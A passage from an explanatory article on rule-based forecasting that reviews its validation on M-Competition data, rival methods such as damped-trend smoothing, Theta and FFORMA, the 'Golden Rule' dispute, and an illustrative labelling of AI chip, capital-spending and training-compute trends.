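Other plausible splits are harder to rule out. Road deaths also equal population times deaths per person, but more driving raises deaths per person while safer driving lowers them, so this split fails step 2. *Describing the Evolution in the Number of Highway Deaths* (Hermans, Wets and Van den Bossche, 2006) uses three parts: exposure to traffic, the risk of an accident and the risk that an accident is fatal. This could separate measures that prevent crashes from measures that help people survive them, but a forecaster would have to multiply three forecasts, each with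 its own error, instead of two.

TRL, a British transport research organisation, split casualties into car occupants, motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and others, because few safety measures affect all road users equally. It used scenarios of future traffic based largely on official forecasts. Splitting a series lets a forecaster use outside information like this for one part and extrapolate another.

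An analyst can use the choice to get a preferred answer. In the invented example, the same five years of data give a forecast of 6,400 or almost 8,000 deaths, depending on whether distance grows by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage. Someone who wants to show that roads are becoming safer can choose the fixed amount and defend it with an equation that looks sensible. An honest analyst can also go wrong by trying ten identities on the withheld data and keeping the best one, because some will do well by luck.

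The best protection is to write down the identity, the labels and the form of each trend before looking at any forecast errors. An analyst who wants to compare several identities should choose one using a stretch of withheld data, then measure its accuracy on a later stretch. If the series is too short for that, averaging the split and direct forecasts limits the error from a bad choice. In the example, the average of 6,400 and 7,600 is 7,000 deaths.

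## Accuracy in tests and forecasting competitions

Collopy and Armstrong tested the whole RBF procedure against simpler methods on 126 annual series from the M-Competition, whereas the tests of labels, contrary trends and splitting each covered one part of it.

### The 1992 validation

The sample contained 70% of the competition's annual series. About a third of them measured national economies, another third measured single organisations, and the rest covered industries and populations. The series ran from 15 to 58 years, with a median of 21, and 87% had a rising basic trend.

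Collopy and Armstrong tuned the rules on 36 series and forecast 18 new ones. They then added those 18 to the tuning set, adjusted the rules, forecast 36 more series, and repeated the process once.

| Test sample | Series used for tuning | New series forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 36 | 18 |
| V2 | 54 | 36 |
| V3 | 90 | 36 |

The results for the 90 new series therefore come from three slightly different rule bases. Collopy and Armstrong wanted to test the process of building rules, not one particular set. The 99 published rules are the last version, so only V3 tests them on new series.

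Armstrong, Adya and Collopy give the MdAPE for each sample. The averages are weighted by the number of series. "Typical method" is the median error of nine methods from the competition, which is roughly what a forecaster could expect from picking one at random.

| Horizon and sample | Random walk | Typical method | Equal weights | RBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year, V1 | 6.4% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
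| 1 year, V2 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 year, V3 | 5.6% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| 1 year, average | 5.8% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 6 years, V1 | 30.1% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 13.0% |
| 6 years, V2 | 24.7% | 18.0% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| 6 years, V3 | 25.2% | 18.0% | 18.4% | 14.2% |
| 6 years, average | 26.0% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 11.9% |

For one-year-ahead forecasts, RBF's average error was half a percentage point lower than that of equal-weights combining. Collopy and Armstrong reported this as a 13% reduction. Armstrong, Green and Graefe later reported it as 18%, which equals the average reduction in V1 and V3, excluding the tie in V2.

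The six-year gain of 42% over equal weights is much larger, but equal weights was a weak benchmark at that horizon. It did slightly worse than the typical method, and RBF's error was 37% below the typical method's. The gain over equal weights varied from 58% in V2 to 23% in V3. The rules had been tuned the most before V3, so gains did not rise steadily with tuning, although the V3 series may have been less suitable.

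Collopy and Armstrong compared RBF with equal weights in nine significance tests, covering three samples and three measures of horizon. RBF did better in all nine, and five of the differences were significant at the 5% level. Combining the samples gave a *p*-value of 0.001 for six-year forecasts and 0.009 for one-year forecasts.

In V3, RBF beat equal weights on 22 of the 36 series (61%) at each of the two horizons. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each series, RBF would do at least that well about one time in eight. RBF had a lower median error than equal weights in V3, but its mean percentage error was higher because it made some large misses.

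### Where the rules helped

Collopy and Armstrong had predicted that RBF would do best on stable series with clear trends, little uncertainty and known causal forces. To check this, they added up each method's errors over all six years, divided the total by the random walk's, and took the median across series.

| Condition | Series | Equal weights | RBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal forces known | 104 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
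| Causal forces unknown | 22 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Basic trend significant | 104 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Basic trend not significant | 22 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Low variation about the trend | 100 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| High variation about the trend | 26 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| No signs of instability | 19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| One sign | 39 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Two signs | 48 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| More than two signs | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

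The results match the prediction. On the 19 most stable series, RBF's relative error was about half that of equal weights. On difficult series the two methods had nearly equal errors, so RBF seems to carry little risk when conditions are poor. Holt's method was riskier. On the 22 series without a significant trend, its error was 50% higher than the random walk's.

These figures are less independent than the validation results. Collopy and Armstrong had tuned the final rules on 90 of the 126 series, so only 36 had not been used for tuning. They justified using all 126 by saying that they had stated their hypotheses beforehand. That guards against inventing an explanation afterwards, but the rules could still fit the tuning series too closely.

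The conditions also overlap. In the test of labels, 92 of the 104 series with identified forces had a significant basic trend. The table contains 104 significant trends in total, so only 12 of the 22 series with unknown forces can have had one. Nearly half of the unknown group lacked a clear trend, compared with about one in nine of the known group.

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy expected the rules to beat equal weights even without subject knowledge, because many of the rules come from general forecasting research. They were surprised that RBF showed no such advantage on the 22 series with unknown causal forces. But when Armstrong and Collopy left out the labels on the other 104 series, RBF kept most of its lead. The poor result on the 22 series was therefore probably due more to the kind of series they were than to the missing labels.

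### Damped-trend smoothing as a rival

The 1992 study used equal weights as its main benchmark, although a stronger one, damped-trend smoothing, was available. Gardner (1999) ran damped-trend smoothing on the same series in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*. This single method already includes one of RBF's main ideas, that a trend should weaken as the horizon lengthens.

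Gardner chose the smoothing constants that minimised the average absolute error over the past data, whereas most researchers minimised squared errors. He thought it made little sense to fit a model by squared error and then judge it by absolute error. His program replaced outliers automatically. He also used plots to identify and remove irrelevant early years from 16 of the 126 series, but he used no causal-force labels.

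He also compared his results with a second rule-based system, which Robert Vokurka, Benito Flores and Stephen Pearce published in 1996. Their program identified the features of a series automatically and then chose among simple exponential smoothing, damped-trend smoothing, classical decomposition and a combination of all the methods. Classical decomposition separates a series into components such as trend and season. In another version, a person looked at the series and chose the method.

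| Horizon and sample | RBF | Damped trend | Vokurka, person chooses | Vokurka, automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year, V1 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 year, V2 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 1 year, V3 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 year, average | 3.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 6 years, V1 | 13.0% | 16.9% | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| 6 years, V2 | 9.1% | 16.1% | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| 6 years, V3 | 14.2% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
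| 6 years, average | 11.9% | 14.8% | 15.5% | 17.0% |

At one year, damped-trend smoothing was about as accurate as RBF. At six years, RBF's average error was 20% lower, but nearly all of that lead came from V2. In V3, the only sample that tests the published rules on new series, damped-trend smoothing had lower six-year errors than RBF, with a median of 12.8% against 14.2% and a mean of 19.1% against 23.6%. Over all six years of V3 combined, the median errors were almost identical, at 8.9% for damped-trend smoothing and 8.7% for RBF.

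Gardner could not test whether these differences were statistically significant because he did not have RBF's error on each series. He suggested that damped-trend smoothing may be the better short-term method and RBF the better long-term one. He found it difficult to argue that either rule-based system was consistently more accurate than damped-trend smoothing, which is much simpler.

Each side was testing its own method, since Gardner and Eddie McKenzie had developed damped-trend smoothing in 1985. However, Gardner reported results for several ways of fitting it, and the accuracy of the main one did not depend on cleaning the data. Its MdAPE across all 126 series and six horizons was 7.8% both with his adjustments and on the original data. The fitting criterion made more difference, as minimising squared errors raised the MdAPE to 8.4% on the original data and 9.0% with the adjustments.

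Damped-trend smoothing performed especially poorly on eight series in V1 and V2. One was the General Motors series, whose final strike year Collopy and Armstrong had adjusted. Sales had fallen by 10% over the last six years of historical data, so damped-trend smoothing projected a further decline, but sales then grew by 250%. Subject knowledge ought to help with such a series, but one striking success is weak evidence of the average benefit.

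Removing General Motors and one other difficult series from V1 lowered damped-trend smoothing's six-year error from 16.9% to 12.3%. RBF's error on the remaining 16 series is unknown, so it isn't clear which method would be more accurate on them. Removing the other six difficult series from V2 lowered damped-trend smoothing's six-year error only from 16.1% to 15.9%, so RBF's large lead in that sample needs another explanation.

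Causal-force labels and other subject knowledge may explain RBF's long-term lead, and its remaining rules may add little beyond what a single damping constant does. Without the labels, RBF had a six-year MdAPE of 14.3% on the 104 series with identified forces, close to damped-trend smoothing's 14.8% on all 126. With them, RBF's error fell to 12.5%. The comparison with damped-trend smoothing is only rough because the two sets of series differ.

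The automatic Vokurka system was less accurate than using damped-trend smoothing every time, even though that was one of the methods it could choose. Across all 126 series and six horizons, the system's MdAPE was 10.5%. The different fitting criterion does not explain the system's lower accuracy, because every version of damped-trend smoothing that Gardner fitted by squared error also did better. The rules must often have selected a worse method or an unhelpful combination. When a person made the choice, the error was 8.4%.

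### Three meanings of equal weights

Collopy and Armstrong compared their system with an equal-weights average, as did Vokurka and colleagues, but the two averages combined different methods. Adya and colleagues, in their paper on the M3-Competition, reported a third version of the average without listing the methods in it. All three sets of figures cover the 36 series in V3.

| Equal-weights average | 1 year | 6 years |
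| --- | --- | --- |
| Collopy and Armstrong | 4.3% | 18.4% |
| Adya and colleagues | 4.9% | 19.3% |
| Vokurka and colleagues | 7.1% | 19.4% |

The M-Competition average used by Collopy and Armstrong combined six smoothing methods. Two of them are identical for annual data, so Holt's method in effect counted twice. All six put the most weight on recent observations, so their forecasts start close to the latest value.

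The Vokurka average covered the methods built into that program. Its one-year error was higher than the random walk's 5.6%, which suggests that at least one of them started from the wrong level. Classical decomposition is the most likely cause, because it usually fits one trend line to the whole series that can end well above or below the latest observation. An error in the starting level matters less after six years of growth, which would explain why the three averages are so close by then.

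How much RBF improves on an average of forecasts depends on which average is used. Over the 90 validation series, RBF's one-year error was 14% below that of the Collopy and Armstrong average and 57% below that of the Vokurka average. The automatic Vokurka system had a one-year error of 3.6%, about half the Vokurka average's 6.9% but no better than the Collopy and Armstrong average's 3.5%. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy described the Vokurka results as similar to those for RBF, but at six years the automatic system's error was 17.0%, against 11.9% for RBF.

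### The M3-Competition

RBF's next large test was the M3-Competition. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reports the results and compares them with those of the two earlier M-Competitions. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, the competition included 24 methods. The 3,003 series comprised 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 at other intervals.

Coding so many series by hand was impractical. Adya and colleagues estimated that two experts needed about five minutes to code ten features of one series and resolve their disagreements, so coding all the series would have taken more than 200 hours. They therefore used a program to detect six of the ten features.

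*Automatic Identification of Time-Series Features for Rule-based Forecasting* (Adya, Collopy and Kennedy, 2001) describes a program that looks for outliers, jumps in level, changes in the basic trend, an unstable recent trend and an unusual last observation, and chooses the form of the trend. It uses simple calculations, such as comparing slopes in different parts of the series to find a change in the basic trend.

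The program's coding generally matched that of human coders except on the form of the trend, and the program flagged features more often. On 122 of the M-Competition series, automated coding gave about the same accuracy as human coding for 30% of the series, better accuracy for half of the rest, and worse accuracy for the other half. Automation therefore saved labour without reducing overall accuracy, and human judgments about outliers and unstable trends added little on these data.

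For the M3 entry, Adya and colleagues used the 64-rule version, entered "unknown" as the causal force for every series, and retuned the damping. They expected RBF to beat the random walk by a clear margin and equal weights by a smaller one, especially on annual data.

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy report that RBF was substantially more accurate than both on the annual series. It was no more accurate than equal weights on quarterly and monthly data. They thought poor tuning might be the reason, since they had made only three changes to the rules for those data. Adya and colleagues found that RBF's advantage on annual data was greatest at long horizons.

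The competition could not show whether causal-force labels work, because every series had the same label. The rules could not separate a growing product from a declining one, and no series could be classed as contrary. The competition tested the rest of the rule base, with the retuned damping. The good annual result is evidence that those parts have some value without subject knowledge. It covers 645 series, so it is stronger evidence than the disappointing result on 22 series in the 1992 study.

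Theta, developed by Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, was the most accurate method overall. Its average error was 13.0%, compared with 13.2% and 13.5% for the commercial programs ForecastPro and ForecastX. These are symmetric percentage errors, which divide each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value. As Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler point out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, the M-Competition had mainly used ordinary percentage errors. The M3 figures are therefore not comparable with the MdAPEs from 1992.

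Theta is simple enough to work out by hand. It first removes any seasonal pattern, then creates two versions of the series. One is the straight regression line, and the other doubles each point's distance from that line. Theta extends the straight line, forecasts the second version by simple exponential smoothing, which assumes no trend, and averages the two forecasts.

For the hypothetical firm, the regression line ends at 201 thousand units, while actual sales are 191 thousand. The second version therefore ends at 181 thousand, twice as far below the line. If the smoothing follows the latest value completely, the forecast for that version stays at 181 thousand. The regression line reaches 297 thousand in year 13, so Theta's forecast is (297 + 181)/2 = 239 thousand. Starting from actual sales and adding half the long-run slope each year gives the same result.

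Theta halves the trend of every series, whereas RBF uses rules to decide how much of each trend to keep. Theta's success shows how well a fixed, cautious treatment of trend can do when the forecaster knows nothing about the series. But its average accuracy overall depends mostly on monthly data. Annual series, for which Collopy and Armstrong designed RBF, supplied only about a tenth of the individual forecasts. Damped-trend smoothing was also strong on the 998 monthly M3 series that Fildes and Petropoulos examined.

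### Learning the weights from data

Collopy and Armstrong hoped that other researchers would replace their rules with "simpler and fewer rules". Forecasters kept matching methods to the features of a series, but they increasingly used computers to learn which methods suited which features, and the resulting systems were not simple.

The best-known example is FFORMA, short for feature-based forecast model averaging, by Pablo Montero-Manso, George Athanasopoulos, Rob Hyndman and Thiyanga Talagala. It came second in the M4-Competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series. FFORMA works as follows:

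1. Take a large collection of series and withhold the last part of each.
2. Calculate 42 features from the earlier part, such as the strength of the trend, the strength of the seasonal pattern and the amount of curvature.
3. Forecast the withheld part with nine standard methods, including the random walk, Theta, ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing, and record each method's error.
4. Train a model made of many small decision trees to turn the features into a score for each method. The training adjusts the scores so that methods with low errors on similar series get more weight.
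5. For a new series, calculate the features, convert the scores into weights that add up to 100%, and average the nine forecasts with those weights.

The conversion raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose there are only three methods, and for the firm's series the model scores damped-trend smoothing 2, Holt's method 1 and the random walk 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. If the methods forecast 228, 253 and 191 thousand units, the combined forecast is about 231 thousand.

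FFORMA is fairly close to RBF, because its decision trees are also sets of if-then rules. The main difference is how the numbers in those rules are set. Collopy and Armstrong tried an automatic search for weights, but they had only 126 series to learn from, and the resulting rules often failed on new series. With 100,000 series, a program can find many more patterns that hold up on new data.

The M4-Competition scored methods by two error measures, each relative to a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, and averaged the results. A score below 1 means a method was more accurate than the no-change forecast. FFORMA scored 0.838, and the winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, scored 0.821. A plain average of three smoothing methods scored 0.898, so FFORMA's complicated weighting gave an error about 7% lower than the plain average.

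FFORMA has no equivalent of a causal-force label. It would treat rising product sales and rising costs in the same way if their past figures had the same features. Its success is therefore considerable evidence about the rules that depend on data, but it doesn't test the labels. Researchers could test them by adding them as another feature and letting the program learn how much weight to give them, but someone would have to label thousands of series.

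A 2018 *Press Release* from the International Institute of Forecasters reported that all six entries based purely on machine learning did poorly. None beat the plain average of smoothing methods, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. This finding is now out of date as a judgment on machine learning, because programs built on decision trees took most of the top places in the 2020 M5-Competition, which used Walmart sales data. These programs learned from many related series at once and could also use prices and calendar events.

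The newest methods are pretrained forecasting models, large neural networks trained once on a huge collection of series that can then forecast an unfamiliar series without being fitted to it. By late 2025, models such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5 were much more accurate than automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark covering several fields.

Most of that benchmark's data were recorded more often than once a year, which lets a model learn daily, weekly and seasonal patterns. A short annual series contains little of this information, so the lead may be smaller there. Rerunning the 1992 test with a pretrained model would not settle this, because the M-Competition series have been public for decades and may have been in the model's training data. A fair comparison would need annual series whose latest values appeared after the model was trained,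 with RBF's labels assigned before those values were known.

### The dispute over conservatism

Many of RBF's rules make a forecast more cautious. Armstrong, Green and Graefe generalized this caution into the "Golden Rule" of forecasting, which is to be conservative.

They first defined the word narrowly, as forecasting less change when uncertainty is high, but gave this up because it led to contradictions. If a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade and investment, for example, cutting its growth forecast would ignore relevant knowledge. Similarly, a firm that has a small share of the baked-bean market and lowers its price by 20% should not forecast unchanged sales.

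Under their final definition, a forecast is conservative if it agrees with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. A forecast of large change can therefore be conservative. For a fast-growing series with strong growth forces, this broad meaning may favour extrapolating the full trend, whereas the narrow meaning favours damping it.

The broad definition is easier to defend, because hardly anyone would recommend ignoring relevant knowledge. It is also harder to test, because forecasters who disagree can each believe that their own forecast respects that knowledge. The rule's practical content is in the checklist of 28 guidelines that Armstrong, Green and Graefe derive from it.

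"Golden Rule of Forecasting: Be Conservative" identified 105 papers with relevant comparisons, of which 102 supported its guidelines. Following a guideline reduced forecast error by 31% on average. But seven of the 28 guidelines had no evidence, and for ten of the 20 with a measured effect, the figure came from a single paper. The average also gives each guideline the same weight, however many papers support it. Weighting the guidelines by the number of papers that measured an effect lowers the reduction to about 25%.

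Following the guideline to use methods that researchers have validated for the situation reduced error by an average of 18% across three papers: the 1992 RBF study, the Vokurka study, and a study by Fildes and Petropoulos, in which simple rules for selecting and weighting methods improved accuracy by 5%. The gains in the first two studies are relative to different equal-weights averages, and neither reflects Gardner's result.

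The *Journal of Business Research* published several commentaries alongside the article. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, described the approach as mainly extrapolating from the present, and questioned how widely the rule applies, how it deals with highly improbable events, and how forecasters should communicate their forecasts. Improbable events are a serious problem for any method that damps trends, because such a method can have the lowest typical error and still miss the rare large changes that matter most to the forecast's user.

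Fildes and Petropoulos saw the rule as aimed at the "average" situation. Forecasters can't tell from such a rule whether the next series will be an exception. In Gardner's comparison, for example, damped-trend smoothing was a good choice for most of the series but failed badly on General Motors, where someone who knew about the strike could have done better.

Green, Armstrong and Graefe replied in *Golden Rule of Forecasting Rearticulated* (2015) that some critics had denied the rule's general applicability without challenging its logic or evidence. Fildes and Petropoulos, at least, had challenged the evidence directly. Green and his colleagues also argued that forecasters should adopt the rule immediately, and said that a single violation increases error by 44%. This figure restates the 31% reduction in error, because undoing a cut of just under 31% requires an increase of 44%.

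Green, Armstrong and Graefe also recommended the checklist as an inexpensive way for people without training to identify unscientific forecasts. An earlier audit by Green and Armstrong shows the risk of using a checklist this way. They checked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's global warming forecasts against 89 forecasting principles and concluded in 2007 that the forecasts violated 72. In the Golden Rule article, Armstrong, Green and Graefe cite this audit as a reason to call the panel's methods invalid.

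Global temperatures have kept rising since then. A reviewer can use a checklist to find faults in how a forecast was made, but those faults do not prove that the forecast is wrong. The panel also based its forecasts on physical knowledge of what greenhouse gases do, and a climate scientist would say that a conservative forecast must be consistent with that knowledge. As with Simon and Ehrlich's metals, the disagreement was about causes, so advice to be conservative could not resolve it.

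## Labelling AI compute and spending series

No published study appears to have applied RBF to data on AI. The closest precedent is a dispute in the early 1990s over how to forecast US spending on information systems, meaning mainly computers, software and the people who run them.

### The dispute over computer spending

Gurbaxani and Mendelson (1990), in *An Integrative Model of Information Systems Spending Growth*, attributed growth in information systems spending to two causes. The first is the spread of new technology, which follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. The second is that computing gets cheaper, so organisations buy more of it. Spending first followed an S-curve and later grew exponentially, and a model with both causes could account for the change. Gurbaxani and Mendelson concluded that such a model would also forecast better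 than a straight line.

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, used this comparison as an example of an unfair test. Gurbaxani and Mendelson fitted their S-curve model to 28 observations and the straight line to two. They also used recent data for the model and older data for the line.

Collopy, Adya and Armstrong (1994), in *Principles for Examining Predictive Validity*, repeated the comparison, withholding the data used to judge the forecasts, choosing well-accepted methods as benchmarks, and making enough forecasts. Their extrapolations included Brown's method, damped-trend smoothing and combined forecasts. They confirmed that adjusting the S-curve models for price mattered, but simple trends were still more accurate.

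In *Modeling vs. Forecasting* (1994), Gurbaxani and Mendelson replied that they had set out to explain spending, so forecasting accuracy was an inadequate test of their model. They also disputed the result, arguing that the linear trends were inferior even by their critics' own criteria.

Shmueli and Koppius found in *Predictive Analytics in Information Systems Research* that information-systems researchers usually assume a model that explains well will also predict well, and rarely test that assumption. This finding gives some support to the critics on the purpose of the model.

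The dispute about accuracy is harder to settle because both sides were forecasting a single national series, and one unusual decade could decide the outcome. The dispute doesn't test RBF because neither side used causal-force labels.

The choice between a straight line and an exponential matters much more for AI series than for slower-growing ones. If a series has been growing by 10% a year, repeating the last yearly increase for two years gives a total rise of 18%, while continuing the 10% growth rate gives 21%. At 70% a year, the two forecasts are 82% and 189%. All the calculations below use multiplicative trends.

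### Labels for six series

The labels in the table and the forecasts based on them are illustrative, but the growth rates are published estimates. Most come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. The rate for algorithmic efficiency comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

| Series | Recent change per year | Label for two years | Label for six years |
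| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | Growth | Growth |
| Capital spending of large technology companies | +70% | Growth | Unknown |
| Price per unit of computation | −33% | Decay | Decay |
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.5-fold | Growth | Unknown |
| Training compute of the largest models | 5-fold | Growth | Split into parts |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 6-fold | Growth | Growth |

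Two years is a natural horizon because a gigawatt data centre takes about that long to build, according to Epoch AI. Companies have already started work on much of the capacity that will open in that time. A six-year label also has to cover construction that nobody has financed yet.

Most of these series are much shorter than the ones Collopy and Armstrong used to tune the rules. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. That is too few years for a program to check whether the last six annual movements went the same way. The forecasts below therefore use only the rules that depend on the label, and assume that every trend method gives the same slope.

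### Installed chips

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

The total chip capacity sold to date is a poor series to label. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, so the total cannot fall and the label "growth" is correct by definition. The capacity sold each quarter is more informative because it can fall. Epoch AI found that this quarterly figure has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a surge in buying. An RBF analyst would treat 2023 as a different process and exclude that year's data.

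The forecast depends on whether the series is yearly additions or the installed total. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the installed stock tripled that year, so about 13.5 million of the total were new. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, they will be 34 million in 2026 and 84 million in 2027, bringing the total to 138 million. If the total instead triples in each of those years, it will reach 182 million.

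The lower figure is more credible because the tripling in 2025 still reflected the small base from earlier years. As the stock gets larger, its growth rate approaches that of the additions. The forecast from additions is that the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

Several growth forces act on this series. Developers want to train larger models, more people use AI, and each dollar buys more computation. Limits on power and finance work against growth, but over two years they seem more likely to slow the growth of sales than to reverse it.

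Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Individual quarters are a poor guide to the trend. For example, the total computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because Broadcom shipped more chips and each was more powerful.

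Plans for individual sites give a partial check on the trend. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the trend continued from November 2026, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Another site could be larger, but the gap is a reason to expect the record to grow more slowly.

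### Capital spending

Capital spending, or capex, is what companies pay for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up capex for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for full-year 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October.

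These figures allow a small test of three simple forecasts. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives Bloomberg's total of $359 billion for the same four companies in 2025 and says they planned to spend about $650 billion as of February. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the growth trend at 70% a year for those four companies and Oracle. The table compares the forecasts with $730 billion, the midpoint of October's guidance.

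| Forecast for 2026 | Billion dollars | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change from 2025 | 359 | 51% too low |
| 70% growth | 610 | 16% too low |
| Companies' plans in February | 650 | 11% too low |

Extending the trend gave an error about a third as large as the no-change forecast's, so a growth label would have worked well for this year. But this test covers only one year, chosen after the outcome was nearly known. The companies' own plans were slightly more accurate than the trend. An analyst who has such plans should use them for the first year and the label for the years they do not cover.

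Epoch AI extrapolated a total of $770 billion for the five companies. Oracle would have to spend $30 billion to $50 billion for the total to reach that figure.

October's guidance leaves between $205 billion and $225 billion for the fourth quarter, which would mean little or no growth from the third. Companies raised their guidance earlier in the year, so they may spend more than this. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, which postpones spending but doesn't show a loss of demand.

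The case against a growth label is that spending has been growing faster than the money available to pay for it. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the five companies' cash spending on property and equipment grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. It projected that if both trends continued, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. At the end of October, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies could no longer cover their spending with cash from operations.

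Individual companies differ widely from the combined figure. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already passed the crossing point by June and Amazon was about to, while Microsoft would not reach it until the third quarter of 2028. All five companies are still profitable, partly because they spread the cost of equipment over several years in their accounts. They can also borrow, sell shares or use savings, so reaching the crossing point doesn't force them to cut spending. It does give lenders and shareholders more influence over the next increase.

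For a two-year forecast, "growth" still seems the better label. With the full trend, the four companies would spend about $2.1 trillion in 2028. Over six years, the same calculation gives $17.6 trillion in 2032, more than half of the current annual output of the United States. A growth label carries no information about a ceiling, and the rules don't damp the trend of a series with a smooth past. "Unknown" is safer for a six-year forecast, though the 1992 damping still gives $10.5 trillion in 2032. The heavier M3 damping gives $2.4 trillion.

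### The price of computation

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. The price of a fixed amount of computation has therefore fallen by about a third a year. "Decay" is the easiest of the six labels to defend for this price series because better designs, larger production runs and competition between chipmakers all push the price down.

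The fall has been uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extended the flat stretch would have missed the price drop that followed. A decay label would have helped only if the forecaster also had a price history covering several generations of chips.

A shortage can raise prices even as designs improve, because sellers can charge more when demand exceeds production. That rise would be contrary to the label, so the forecaster should not extend it.

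Changes in measurement can look like changes in price. For Google's chips, Epoch AI uses the price that Google pays its suppliers. Google began selling the chips to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, and Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all customers pay. If outside customers pay more, the estimated price will jump even though the technology has not changed. The analyst should correct for this jump when cleaning the data.

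The growth rate also depends on the unit. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Agents need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have improved in all three. The price of running an agent may therefore have fallen faster than the price of an operation.

The price of a fixed level of performance is another separate series. Epoch AI estimates that it has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Much of that fall comes from better algorithms, so a forecaster who used this series as the price of computation and then added algorithmic efficiency would count the same progress twice.

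### A two-year forecast of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. A natural way to split it is

training compute = spending on the run × operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the direct estimate. The match may be partly luck, because the estimates cover different periods and only the performance-per-dollar figure is stated to be in constant dollars.

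Both parts push training compute up, so this split does not meet the condition that the parts have opposite trends. The series is split because one label is much more certain than the other. Operations per dollar is the inverse of the price of computation, so the same forces act on it in the opposite direction, and its label is "growth" at any horizon up to six years.

The growth forces for spending on the largest training runs are competition between developers and the gains from training on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals also include research and serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of one run.

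The main reason for doubt is that training costs are growing about twice as fast as the capital spending of the companies that build most of the data centres. If both trends continued, the cost of the largest run relative to that spending would double every year. Other users still have most of the world's chips, so developers can take a larger share for a few years, but that share cannot keep doubling.

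The table shows two-year forecasts in which operations per dollar is always labelled "growth" and the label for spending varies. The forecasts start from 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI's summary lists as the largest known training run.

| Label for spending | Spending | Operations per dollar | Training compute | Forecast in operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
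| Growth | 12.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 27-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Unknown, 1992 damping | 10.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 24-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Unknown, M3 damping | 9.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 22-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| No-change forecast of spending | 1 | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

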